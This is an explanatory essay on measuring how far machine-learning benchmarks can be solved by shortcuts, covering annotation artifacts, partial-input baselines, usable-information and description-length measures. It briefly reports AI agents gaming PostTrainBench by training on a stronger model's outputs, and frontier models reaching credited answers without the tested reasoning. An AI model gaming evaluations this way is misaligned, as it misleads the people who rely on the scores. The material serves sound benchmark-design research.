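# Estimating how easily a benchmark can be solved by shortcuts

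## What it means for a benchmark to be cheatable

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers and a rule for scoring them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. A benchmark is cheatable when a model can score well on it without the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. The word comes from *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019), which used it for datasets on which a model gets high accuracy while seeing only part of each question.

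Most benchmarks split their data into a training set and a test set, let developers do anything they like with the training set, and rank the models on the test set, as Moritz Hardt describes in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. People care about the ranking because of what the test questions represent. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which such a score supports a claim about the phenomenon. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model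 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

A benchmark is cheatable if there is an easier way to get the answers than using the skill it is meant to test. This can be true even when the questions cover that skill well. Poor coverage is a separate problem that can also make a score misleading. For example, AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so it is a poor guide to how a model handles large numbers.

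### The word "nobody"

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), from 2015, tests whether a model can work out how two sentences relate. Paid online workers read photo captions (the premises) and wrote three sentences (the hypotheses) for each. One had to be definitely true given the caption (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely not true (contradiction). The model is given a premise with one hypothesis and has to pick the relation. Doing this properly requires comparing the two sentences.

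The workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses had many captions to get through, and some contradictions are quick to write. One way is to say that nobody is there. Another is to say that someone is sleeping, which contradicts almost anything a person might be doing in a photograph. In a sample of about 134,000 SNLI pairs, Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, found "Nobody" in 592 hypotheses, 93% of them contradictions. "Sleeping" appeared 1,747 times, and 84% of those were contradictions. A model that has learned these patterns can often identify the relation from the hypothesis alone.

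Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found similar habits behind the other two labels. Workers wrote entailed sentences by replacing specific words with general ones (a dog became an animal, a beach became "outdoors") and neutral sentences by adding a purpose or an adjective. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. The example in the instructions started with two dogs running through a field, then gave animals outdoors for the entailed sentence and puppies running to catch a stick for the neutral one.

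An *artifact* is an unintended pattern of this kind that comes from how a dataset was made, such as the link between "nobody" and contradiction. A *shortcut* is a way of getting the right answers on a benchmark without the skill it is meant to measure, such as answering "contradiction" whenever "nobody" appears. *Cheatability* is how well a model can score through shortcuts and how little effort that takes. It is a matter of degree, and SNLI is quite cheatable, since a simple text classifier that never sees the caption gets about two thirds of the answers right.

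The problem remains when language models replace the workers. Proebsting and Poliak gave the SNLI instructions to models, and GPT-4 put the phrase "swimming in a pool" into more than 10,000 contradictions.

Checking individual items while building the dataset would not have helped much to reveal the problem. When a hypothesis begins with "Nobody" and the pair is labeled a contradiction, the label is almost certainly right. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, artifacts don't make any particular example incorrect, and the fault lies in the distribution. "Nobody" also appears only 592 times in 134,000 pairs, so a reviewer who reads 200 pairs at random should expect to see it about once, which is not enough to show a pattern. Feng and colleagues make the more general point that people reason about examples one by one, while models find patterns that recur across the whole set.

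### Why a matching test set cannot expose a shortcut

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to test a model on questions it has not trained on. This catches memorisation of the training set but not shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account of why.

Geirhos and colleagues treat a trained model as a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to answers, and sort the possible rules into nested groups. Only some rules fit the training data. Of those, only some also work on new data from the same source; the rest have overfitted. Of the rules that work on this new data, only some keep working when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues call the ones that then fail shortcuts.

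"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small neural network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could use at least three rules to classify them, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It learned position, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when position no longer matched shape.

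A test score estimates the probability that a rule answers correctly on a question from the process that generated the test. If the shape rule and the position rule are both correct on every image that process produces, the probability is 1 for both, and a million more test images would not distinguish them. The same reasoning applies to SNLI, although the shortcut matches the correct answer less closely there. The same workers' habits shaped the training and test questions, so a rule about "nobody" that improves accuracy in training should improve it about as much on the test.

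Image classifiers that recognise cows on grass can fail on a cow at the beach. Another system appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token in the image, and used the pneumonia rate at that hospital in its predictions.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore want tests on systematically different data. They concede that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder" and that nobody can write down the intended rule for complex problems. A designer who has only one dataset can instead remove the information that the skill requires, such as the caption, and measure how much of the score remains.

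### Existence, learnability and use

Calling a benchmark cheatable can mean that its data contain an exploitable pattern, that a model can learn that pattern, or that a given model actually uses it. These claims are easily confused, but they require different evidence.

A 2019 case shows how to test whether a benchmark contains a shortcut, whether a model can learn it, and whether the model uses it. Benjamin Heinzerling described the case in The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*. BERT, then a leading language model, had scored 77% on a test of argument comprehension, where the task was to choose which of two statements makes an argument valid and guessing gives 50%. The researchers Niven and Kao were suspicious. They counted words and found that "not", "is" or "do" in a statement predicted the right choice better than chance, so a pattern existed. When they gave BERT only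 the two statements, without the argument, it still scored 71%, so a model could learn the pattern. They then built a version of the dataset in which the cue words carried no information, and accuracy fell to chance, which is evidence that BERT had been using the pattern.

Counting the predictive patterns in a benchmark's data is not enough to determine which ones a model will learn, and different models may learn different ones. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the label, how easily a model can extract it, and how heavily the trained model relies on it. They built artificial datasets with a core feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was less reliable but had a stronger signal in the input. Networks with non-linear layers relied on the shortcut more than a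 statistically optimal classifier would, and could end up preferring it to the core feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, while linear models were relatively unbiased.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic judge to read recent frontier models' solutions to hard science problems. The judge found that, depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers that earned credit bypassed the reasoning the problem was testing. One problem asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root of the product to estimate where the primes lie, then tried nearby candidates until a product matched. This shortcut works without any artifact because the scorer checks only the final answer. The percentages are rough, because the judge agreed with human experts on about three quarters of solutions and missed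 39% of the shortcuts the experts had confirmed. By the same figures, the experts had passed about a third of the solutions it flagged.

### Knowledge, regularities and contamination

A model can sometimes answer a question about a picture correctly without seeing the picture. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The model may use knowledge of the world, such as the usual height of refrigerators when asked how tall the refrigerator is. Or it may have learned something about the dataset. In VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial understanding from video, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, another visual benchmark, some questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 such questions that include them, while a bookcase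 is the correct answer in none of 42.

General knowledge and regularities in the dataset both make the picture redundant, and Brown and colleagues count both as shortcuts. A model already has general knowledge, and larger models tend to have more of it. On MMMU, a benchmark of knowledge-heavy questions about images, larger language models score higher without the images, but on VSI-Bench they do not. A model has to learn a regularity such as the run of "2"s from questions made in the same way, and that regularity is useless outside the dataset.

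Using knowledge is also harder to condemn, because the knowledge may be part of the skill being tested. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) describe a model that is not shown the question, only four answer options: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. The model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a plain shortcut. It might also reason that the other three do not degrade, guess that the question was about recycling, and answer that question. The paper treats the second route as much less of a problem, because the model has more or less answered the original question.

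Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's earlier training data, is different from exploiting an artifact. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes two students who both score 92%, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key. A student who uses an artifact has never seen the key, but has noticed that the longest option is usually wrong. Keeping the test set private protects the key but does not remove the pattern in option length.

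Contamination and shortcut use are hard to tell apart when a model has trained on many questions from the same template as the test. Angulo and colleagues class this as a form of contamination, even though the test questions themselves are new. Under a narrower definition, which counts only exposure to the test questions, the model is exploiting a regularity. A private test set offers no protection in either case, and Angulo and colleagues recommend changing names and numbers in the questions to see whether the score holds.

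### The case for estimating before release

*What does your benchmark actually measure?* (Shashwat Goel, writing as shash42, 2026) argues that a shortcut matters even if current models do not exploit it, because models will come to do so. On this view, a benchmark measures the simplest way to raise its score. Once people treat the score as a sign of progress, developers look for that way, and training pushes models towards it by rewarding whatever raises the score. One example is PostTrainBench, which gives AI agents ten hours on a single processor to improve small language models. People read it as a measure of progress towards AI that improves itself, but the two leading agents mostly found a stronger model's published reasoning and trained the small models on it, which does not help anyone already at the frontier.

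In a Max Planck Institute essay, Hardt offers a serious reply to Goel. Hardt grants that researchers have always gamed benchmarks, but observes that the rankings held up anyway in the years of ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark that drove the field in the 2010s. The order of the models largely carried over from one dataset to the next, even though their accuracies did not. If every model takes the same shortcuts to the same degree, the comparison still holds. But Hardt does not expect this to continue, because models now train on unknown parts of the internet and some are better prepared for a given test than others. The figures from Ren and colleagues also suggest that shortcuts can change a ranking. GPT-5.5 beat Kimi K3 by 48.1% to 46.9% on final answers, but lost by 38.0% to 41.7% when only correct answers without a shortcut counted. The judge's imprecision makes this reversal suggestive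 at best, but it is the kind of error that Goel has in mind.

Shortcuts are easier to fix before a benchmark is released than after. For a question that a model can answer blind, Brown and colleagues list three options: vary the answers, rewrite the question, or knowingly accept the bias. TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, got a new two-option format in 2025 after outsiders showed how to game the old one. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, then found that six surface features of the answers, chiefly negation, pick out the true ones 68.9% of the time without the question, where chance is 50%. Some of this is natural, since the right response to a misconception is often "no". Artifacts can also spread to other benchmarks. In HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can spot made-up answers, the made-up answers average 11.2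 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Of the 14,900 test examples in HaluBench, a later benchmark, 10,000 are copied word for word from HaluEval QA.

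## What quantity the estimates measure

The score of about two thirds on SNLI without the captions depends on the text classifier as well as the dataset. A stronger classifier might score higher, and the same one would probably score lower if given only the first word of each hypothesis, or if trained on a hundred examples instead of several hundred thousand. Cheatability therefore has a value only relative to three choices about the probe, which is the model or rule that the designer sets to answer the benchmark without the information the intended skill needs. The choices are what input the probe gets, which family of models it comes from, and how much data it trains on.

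### Representation bias

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, give a definition with a place for each choice. Their *representation bias* is the expected held-out accuracy of a family of models on given features. They write it R(Φ, S, M), where S is the dataset, Φ the features that a model receives from each item, and M the family. To compute it, draw a random part T of the dataset, train a model from M on everything else, and record its accuracy on T. The representation bias is the average over all the draws one could have made:

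R(Φ, S, M) = average over T of [accuracy on T of a model trained on the rest of S]

The size of T settles how much data the model trains on.

The same average can run over items instead of draws. Each item's score is then how often a model that did not train on it predicts its label correctly. Le Bras and colleagues call this the item's predictability score, and their filtering algorithm, AFLite, removes the items that score highest. Brown and colleagues compute a similar bias score for each question of a visual benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, it is the probability that a held-out probe assigns to the right option, so if the probe gives that option a 70% probability, the question scores 0.7 rather than 1.

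A synthetic test in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* shows how much the choice of classifier and features matters. The points of two classes lie in concentric circles, so a classifier with a curved boundary can separate them but a linear one cannot. Le Bras and colleagues then added features to every point. These features indicated the class for 75% of the points in each class and were noise for the rest. The linear classifier now did much better, although it still could not separate the classes using the original coordinates alone.

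The definition does not require the features to be illegitimate. If Φ contains the whole question, a high representation bias may only mean that the models have the skill. Representation bias measures cheatability when the designer chooses features that leave out something the skill requires, such as the captions in SNLI. Later sections call the result a shortcut score.

### Information that a model can use

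Accuracy ignores how confident a probe is. With three possible labels, a probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.34 and the others 0.33 each scores the same as one that gives the correct label 0.99. Information theory provides a finer measure, but the classical version has a flaw for this purpose, which is easiest to see with encrypted text.

Take a set of reviews labeled positive or negative, and encrypt them. Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, doesn't change, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the reviews and read them. A text classifier trained on the encrypted reviews would nevertheless learn next to nothing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore measure information relative to a limited observer. The observer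 can use only models from some family V. Each model f takes an input, or an empty input ∅, and returns a probability for every label. The definitions are:

H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log2 f[∅](Y) that any f in V achieves

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log2 f[X](Y) that any f in V achieves

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

A model's penalty on an example is −log2 of the probability it gave the right label, measured in bits. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 1 for one half, and 2 for one quarter. H_V(Y) is the average penalty of the best model in V that sees nothing, and H_V(Y|X) is the average penalty of the best model in V that sees X. Subtracting the second from the first gives I_V(X→Y), the *V-usable information*. It is close to zero for the encrypted reviews and rises when they are decrypted. If V contains every possible function, the usable information equals Shannon's mutual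 information. Xu and colleagues add the condition that a model in V may always ignore its input, so seeing X cannot raise the best model's average penalty, and the usable information is never negative.

To turn this into a measure of shortcuts, let X be the part of the question that the designer leaves visible. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, did this for SNLI with the language model BERT. They trained one model on the input and another on an empty string, then compared the two on held-out pairs. Averaged equally over the three labels, their figures are about 1.19 bits for the full pair, 0.57 bits for the hypothesis alone, and almost exactly zero for the caption alone. A three-way label holds at most log2 3, or 1.58 bits. The hypothesis alone therefore supplied nearly half of the information that BERT could use, and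 the caption added roughly another 0.62 bits.

The result was more lopsided for a hate-speech dataset. The posts held 0.724 bits of usable information about their labels, and 0.490 bits remained when Ethayarajh and colleagues deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words. The words still added 0.482 bits when the sentiment of the post was already known, so negative tone explained almost none of their value. Because the measure is in bits, the figures can be compared across datasets with different labels, an advantage that *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also stresses.

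### The score of a single item

Ethayarajh and colleagues define a version for single items, *pointwise V-information* or PVI. Let g be the best model without the input and g′ the best model with it. For an item with input x and right label y:

PVI(x→y) = −log2 g[∅](y) + log2 g′[x](y)

Suppose the three labels are equally likely and a probe that sees only the hypothesis gives the right label a probability of 0.7. The model without input gives it a probability of 1/3. The item's PVI is then log2 3 + log2 0.7 = 1.585 − 0.515, or about 1.07 bits. If the probe gave the right label a probability of only 0.2, the PVI would be −0.74 bits, because 0.2 is lower than the 1/3 assigned without the hypothesis. The usable information is the average PVI over all items.

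In this setting PVI is the base-2 logarithm of the item's bias score divided by chance (0.7 ÷ 1/3 = 2.1, and log2 2.1 = 1.07), so the two measures rank the items identically. But a confident error lowers the average probability only a little, while it lowers the average PVI a great deal. For example, one SNLI pair is wrongly labeled "entailment", though its caption is about a woman laughing and its hypothesis is "The woman is not laughing". BERT, given both sentences, assigned that label so little probability that the PVI was −7.9 bits. A few such items can pull down the average PVI for a whole dataset.

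PVI on the full input measures difficulty. It gives evidence of shortcuts only when the input lacks the information the skill needs. *Measuring Adversarial Datasets* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared film reviews with versions that people had minimally edited to reverse the sentiment. After the edits, PVI on the full text rose slightly, which suggests the reviews became easier, while a separate measure of spurious patterns fell. Neither change was statistically significant, so the example mainly illustrates that the two measures can move in opposite directions and that a higher PVI on the full text need not mean more shortcuts.

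### Why a probe gives a lower bound

Suppose a small family of models, such as linear classifiers on word counts, is contained in a larger family. The best model in the larger family is at least as accurate as the best in the smaller one, because the larger family includes that model too. For bits, Xu and colleagues prove that neither H_V(Y) nor H_V(Y|X) can rise when the family grows. Usable information, I_V(X→Y), is the first minus the second, so it could still fall if H_V(Y) fell by more. Ethayarajh and colleagues rule this out by requiring that both families be able to match the overall frequencies of the labels. H_V(Y) is then the same for both families, so I_V(X→Y) is at least as high for the larger one.

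A probe is a single model from a single family, so its true accuracy cannot exceed that of the best model with the same access. It therefore gives a lower bound on cheatability. On the two-option version of TruthfulQA, for example, a probe using the six surface features reaches 68.9%. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on the answers alone and reached 83%. The 68.9% is a valid lower bound, but a designer who relied on it alone would have missed almost half of the accuracy above chance that shortcuts are known to give. The 83% is also a lower bound, and nobody knows how much higher the best possible probe would score.

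This argument applies to the score that the best model in a family would get on unlimited data. Real estimates come from finite datasets, which can make them wrong in two ways. First, a probe can score well by luck. On 200 two-option questions, a probe that only guesses will score 55% or more about 9% of the time. Its measured score is then higher than its true accuracy, and may be higher than the true accuracy of even the best possible probe.

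Training can also fail to find the best model in a family, and a richer family allows more ways to overfit. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models on SNLI for ten passes through the data. The estimates of usable information were similar for the first three passes, then diverged and fell, and all four were lowest at the tenth. Test accuracy had fallen only slightly by then, because the models became less certain of the right labels long before they started to choose wrong ones. An estimate in bits is therefore more sensitive to overtraining than accuracy is.

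Brown and colleagues found a related oddity on MMMU, a knowledge-heavy visual benchmark. They trained a language model on the text of some questions and tested it on the others, without images. Training lowered the model's average probability on the right option by 0.7 points but raised the share of questions on which it ranked that option first by 5.4 points. The best model that training could have reached cannot be worse than the starting model, since training could have left it unchanged. Whether training appeared to help depended on the measure, and a sensible reading is that there was little to learn.

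Xu and colleagues bound the error from finite data. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error is no more than the sum of a term for the flexibility of the family and a second term, 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N), where N is the number of examples and B caps the size of any log probability. With 1,000 questions, B = 5 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.77 nats, or 1.1 bits, which is 70% of the maximum entropy of a three-way label. The bound shows why simple families and large datasets give tighter estimates, but it's too loose to guarantee an accurate estimate for a typical benchmark. A more practical check is to add training data and see whether the estimate changes. For BERT on SNLI, Ethayarajh and colleagues got the same result on average from 80% of the training data as from all of it.

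### The ceiling for telling right options from wrong ones

In one simplified setting, the best possible score has an exact formula. A judge sees one answer option at a time, without its question, and has to say whether it is right or wrong. Right and wrong options appear in equal numbers. Let P(x) be the probability that a right option has the text x, and Q(x) the probability that a wrong option does. The *total variation distance* (TV) between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all texts x. TV is 0 if P and Q are identical, and 1 if no text could be both a right option and a wrong one.

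The best strategy, as *Mimic and Classify* (2018) sets out, is to call an option right whenever P(x) is larger than Q(x). Each text then contributes half of the larger of the two probabilities to the judge's accuracy. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. Summed over all texts, the first part gives 1 and the second gives TV, so:

best accuracy = (1 + TV)/2

Suppose the judge can see only whether an option contains a negation, and that 60% of right options and 30% of wrong options contain one. TV is then 0.3, and the formula gives an accuracy of 65%. The judge achieves this by calling options with a negation right and the rest wrong, which is correct for 60% of the right options and 70% of the wrong ones. A judge who sees the full text can also see whether it contains a negation, so TV for the full text is at least 0.3.

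Nobody knows P and Q for real answer options, so in practice a classifier's accuracy is used to bound TV. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves that TV is at least 2 × accuracy − 1 for any classifier. Chandak and colleagues use the same lower-bound argument to interpret their own scores, since any single classifier only bounds how separable the right and wrong choices are. The bound assumes the true accuracy, which a designer has to estimate, so *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) subtracts a margin for sampling error. It also warns that the usual cutoff, calling an option right when the classifier scores it above one half, can be far from the best one, so a low bound may come from the cutoff rather than from clean data.

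### Correcting for chance

Benchmarks seldom show options singly. They show two, four or ten together, and guessing earns a different score in each case. To compare them, imagine that a share g of the questions gives the answer away completely and that the probe guesses on the rest. Its score is then g + (1 − g) × chance. Solving for g gives the usual correction:

g = (score − chance)/(1 − chance)

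Chandak and colleagues trained models on the answer choices alone for three benchmarks, including MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more choices per question.

| Benchmark | Options | Score without the question | Chance | Equivalent share given away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 10% | 0.34 |
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 25% | 0.19 |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 2 | 83% | 50% | 0.66 |

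The raw scores of MMLU-Pro and MMLU differ by only two points, but after the correction for guessing, MMLU-Pro looks nearly twice as exposed to shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues treat the raw score as a lower bound on the fraction of items that can be solved without seeing the question. That bound is a little too high because some of the 41% answered correctly on MMLU-Pro are lucky guesses, so the corrected 0.34 is the safer figure.

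The share is the fraction of questions that would have to be fully solvable by shortcuts to produce the observed score, if the probe guessed on the rest. The same score can arise in other ways. A score of 83% on two-option questions could mean that shortcuts reveal the answer to 66% of the questions and nothing about the others, or that every question contains enough clues for a probe to be right 83% of the time. Deleting the worst items works well in the first case but hardly at all in the second. Per-item scores help distinguish the two cases.

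The correction also does not make tests with different numbers of options fully comparable. In the earlier example, negations appear in 60% of right options and 30% of wrong ones. If a benchmark draws its options independently, the best probe picks at random among the negated options, or among all the options if none has a negation. With two options it scores 65%, which corrects to 0.30. With four it scores 41.4%, or 0.22, and with ten 19.6%, or 0.11. The artifact is the same each time, but when there are more wrong options, more of them tend to contain negations. If the artifacts in MMLU-Pro are weak and widespread like this one, the gap between its 0.34 and MMLU's 0.19 understates how much more its options reveal.

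The chance baseline needs care when some answers are more common than others. On VSI-Bench's counting questions, always answering "2" gets most of them right. V-usable information subtracts this advantage because the model given an empty input also learns which answers are common. This is convenient for comparing datasets, but a benchmark with zero usable information in its text can still be easy to game by always giving the same answer. A designer who reports usable information in bits should therefore also report the score from always giving the most common answer.

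### How little data a shortcut needs

Two benchmarks can have the same shortcut score even though a probe needs 100 examples to find the shortcut in one and 5,000 in the other. The first is in one sense easier to solve by shortcut, but a single score at the end of training does not show this. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) measures the difference with *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit a dataset's labels to someone who already has the inputs.

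Their method works like a game between a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the inputs, the same learning algorithm and identical untrained models. Alice sends the first label, using a code that costs −log2 of the probability their model gave it. Both then train on that label, and Alice sends the next one with the improved model. After N labels the total cost is:

L = sum over n from 1 to N of −log2 p_n(y_n | x_n)

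where p_n is the model trained on the labels before the nth. This total is the area under the learning curve, the plot of the model's loss against the amount of training data. A pattern that the model learns early makes all the later labels cheap. Retraining after every label would take far too long, so Perez and colleagues sent the labels in nine blocks, the first of 64 labels and the later ones progressively larger, and averaged the totals over five random seeds.

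Without a shortcut, encoding the labels of 10,000 two-option questions takes 1 bit per label, or 10,000 bits in total. If a probe learns a shortcut after 100 labels, and the shortcut halves the bits needed for each later label, the total is 100 + 9,900 × 0.5 = 5,050 bits. If the probe needs 5,000 labels to learn an equally strong shortcut, the total is 7,500 bits, even though the final accuracy could be the same. *MultiContrievers* (2024) divides the total without a model by the total with one, which would give 1.98 and 1.33 here, and calls the ratio extractability. It treats a high ratio as a predictor that models will use the feature as a shortcut.

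The questions in HotpotQA are supposed to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, and researchers disagreed about whether breaking them into simpler subquestions helps a model. Perez and colleagues found that marking the paragraphs that answered the subquestions shortened the description of the labels. For a pretrained model, the help peaked partway through training and shrank as the model saw more of the data. Some earlier studies had measured the effect only at the end of training and concluded that the subquestions barely mattered. A designer who tests a shortcut only after full training could wrongly conclude the same about the shortcut.

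Description length depends on the learning algorithm, so Perez and colleagues compare only lengths obtained with the same algorithm. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that it also depends on the order of the examples, and consider it unsuitable for measuring a dataset's difficulty. Averaging over several shuffled orders addresses much of that objection. The total length also grows with the number of labeled examples, so a designer comparing two benchmarks needs samples of equal size.

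*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) uses the same idea to predict which pattern a model will learn. In its theory, a learner minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the extra bits needed for each example the model predicts imperfectly. A simple rule gives the lower total on small datasets because it takes few bits to describe. A complex rule that predicts better gives the lower total once there are enough examples to make up for its longer description. If the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but needs 0.1 fewer bits per example, the switch comes at 10,000 examples.

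Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify images of handwritten digits as below or above 5. The color of the digit was a simple but unreliable clue. A watermark at the edge was a good clue, but using it meant memorising many separate patterns. As the theory predicted, with more data the networks switched from relying on the color to relying on the shape of the digit, which is the intended skill. In the setting with watermarks, they switched from the shape to the watermarks when given still more data.

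The images were partly artificial, so the thresholds don't carry over to real benchmarks, but the direction of the effect matters for anyone who trains a probe on a small test set. A probe trained on 1,000 questions can find simple shortcuts but may miss a complicated one that a developer's model could learn from 100,000 questions made with the same templates.

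## Hiding part of the input

The oldest way to estimate how easily a benchmark can be solved by shortcuts is to remove part of the input that the skill requires and measure how well a model does with the rest. Researchers call this a *partial-input baseline*. The removed part is the caption in SNLI and the picture in a set of questions about pictures. In a multiple-choice exam, it can be the question itself, which leaves only the answer options. The designer removes that part from every example, keeps the labels, and trains an ordinary model on what remains. With a large language model, the designer can skip the training and put what remains in a prompt. The designer then compares the score with chance, with the score for always giving the most frequent answer, and with the score of a similar model that gets the full input.

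A score on partial input can be very misleading unless it is compared with the score from always giving the most frequent answer. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained the same kind of network on only the hypotheses of ten inference datasets. On Add-one RTE, a test of adjectives and nouns, the network scored 85.3% by giving every test pair the same label, which was correct for 85.3% of them. On SNLI it scored 69.0%, while the most common label covers only 34.3% of the test pairs, so it had learned a great deal from the hypotheses.

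The designer also has to delete the information from the training examples, not just the test. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on complete SNLI pairs and removed the captions only at test time. It scored 45.3%. Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *PECO*, trained a version of RoBERTa without the captions, and it scored 71.6%. The 45.3% score greatly underestimates how much of SNLI can be solved without captions, because the model had learned to use captions that were then missing. Huang and Zhu took the low score as a sign that RoBERTa is robust, which may be right.

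### From story endings to photographs

The idea is older than SNLI. Poliak and colleagues trace it to 2009, when inference datasets were tested with a model that only counted words. They also describe a 2017 result on the Story Cloze task, where a model reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. A linear classifier that ignored the story and used only the style of the endings got the best score at the time.

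*Ask Your Neurons* (2016) reports a similar result for questions about photographs. The test used 297 questions from a reduced version of DAQUAR, an early dataset of such questions. The best model got 34.7% right with the photographs and 32.3% without them, a difference of seven questions. People who answered DAQUAR's questions without the photographs scored more than nine points below the best question-only model.

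The larger VQA dataset has 614,000 questions about 204,000 images. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) trained a network on the questions alone, and it scored 48.2%. Always answering "yes" scored 27.4%. A matching network that also received the image scored 54.4%, and the winner of that year's VQA competition scored 60.4%. The questions alone help predict the answers partly because the people who wrote them were looking at the image, so they asked about a clock tower only when there was one. Answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a" scores 87%. Other patterns probably come from what people photograph. For example, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that start with "What sport is".

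In 2018, two groups applied the method to SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that counts words and word pairs, and got 67.0% accuracy. On MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with sentences from many genres, it got 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, where always guessing the most common label gives about 35%. Sentence length provided some of the signal. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral, and about half of those with five words or fewer were entailments.

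Poliak and colleagues trained a network on the hypothesis alone, and it beat always guessing the most frequent label on six of their ten datasets. The largest gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where workers had written a hypothesis for each label. Artifacts also appeared in SPR, which researchers generated from templates. The network scored 86.6% there, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that read both sentences.

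Designers responded with datasets meant to avoid the problem, and Saxon and colleagues tested several of them with RoBERTa and similar models. The table gives some of their results, with those of Goyal and colleagues for comparison. The last column shows what share of the model's advantage over always giving the most frequent answer remains when the information is missing.

| Benchmark | Withheld | Score without it | Most frequent answer | Score with full input | Advantage that survives |
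|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | premise | 71.6% | 33.8% | 90.6% | 67% |
| ANLI | premise | 48.2% | 33.5% | 54.0% | 72% |
| OCNLI (Chinese) | premise | 61.5% | 36.8% | 71.8% | 71% |
| Debiased SNLI | premise | 65.3% | 35.5% | 95.6% | 50% |
| CAugNLI | premise | 39.0% | 33.9% | 84.7% | 10% |
| VQA | image | 48.2% | 27.4% | 54.4% | 77% |

Saxon and colleagues divide the score without the premise by the full score. This makes ANLI look worst of the inference datasets in the table, at 89%, but always giving ANLI's most common label would recover 62% of the full score. Subtracting the score for always giving the most common label from both scores first, as in the last column, puts ANLI level with OCNLI and not far above SNLI. ANLI's result is still disappointing, since people wrote its hypotheses specifically to defeat strong models.

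CAugNLI, whose writers edited existing sentences to change the label, does far better than the rest. This may be partly because it has only 8,300 training pairs, compared with SNLI's 550,000, so a probe has less to learn from.

A more powerful probe changed the results more on some datasets than on others. On SNLI, fastText, a word counter, scored 67.0%, the network of Poliak and colleagues 69.0%, and RoBERTa 71.6%, so counting words was enough to detect most of what RoBERTa detected. But on SICK, another of the ten datasets, the network of Poliak and colleagues did no better than always guessing the most frequent label, while RoBERTa later beat that baseline by four points.

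### Word counts and simple features

Counting can reveal some artifacts without training any model. Huang and Zhu take a feature, such as a word, a negation or a spelling mistake, and collect all the examples that contain it. They then compute:

cueness = (mean squared deviation of the label shares from an even split) / exp(JSD)

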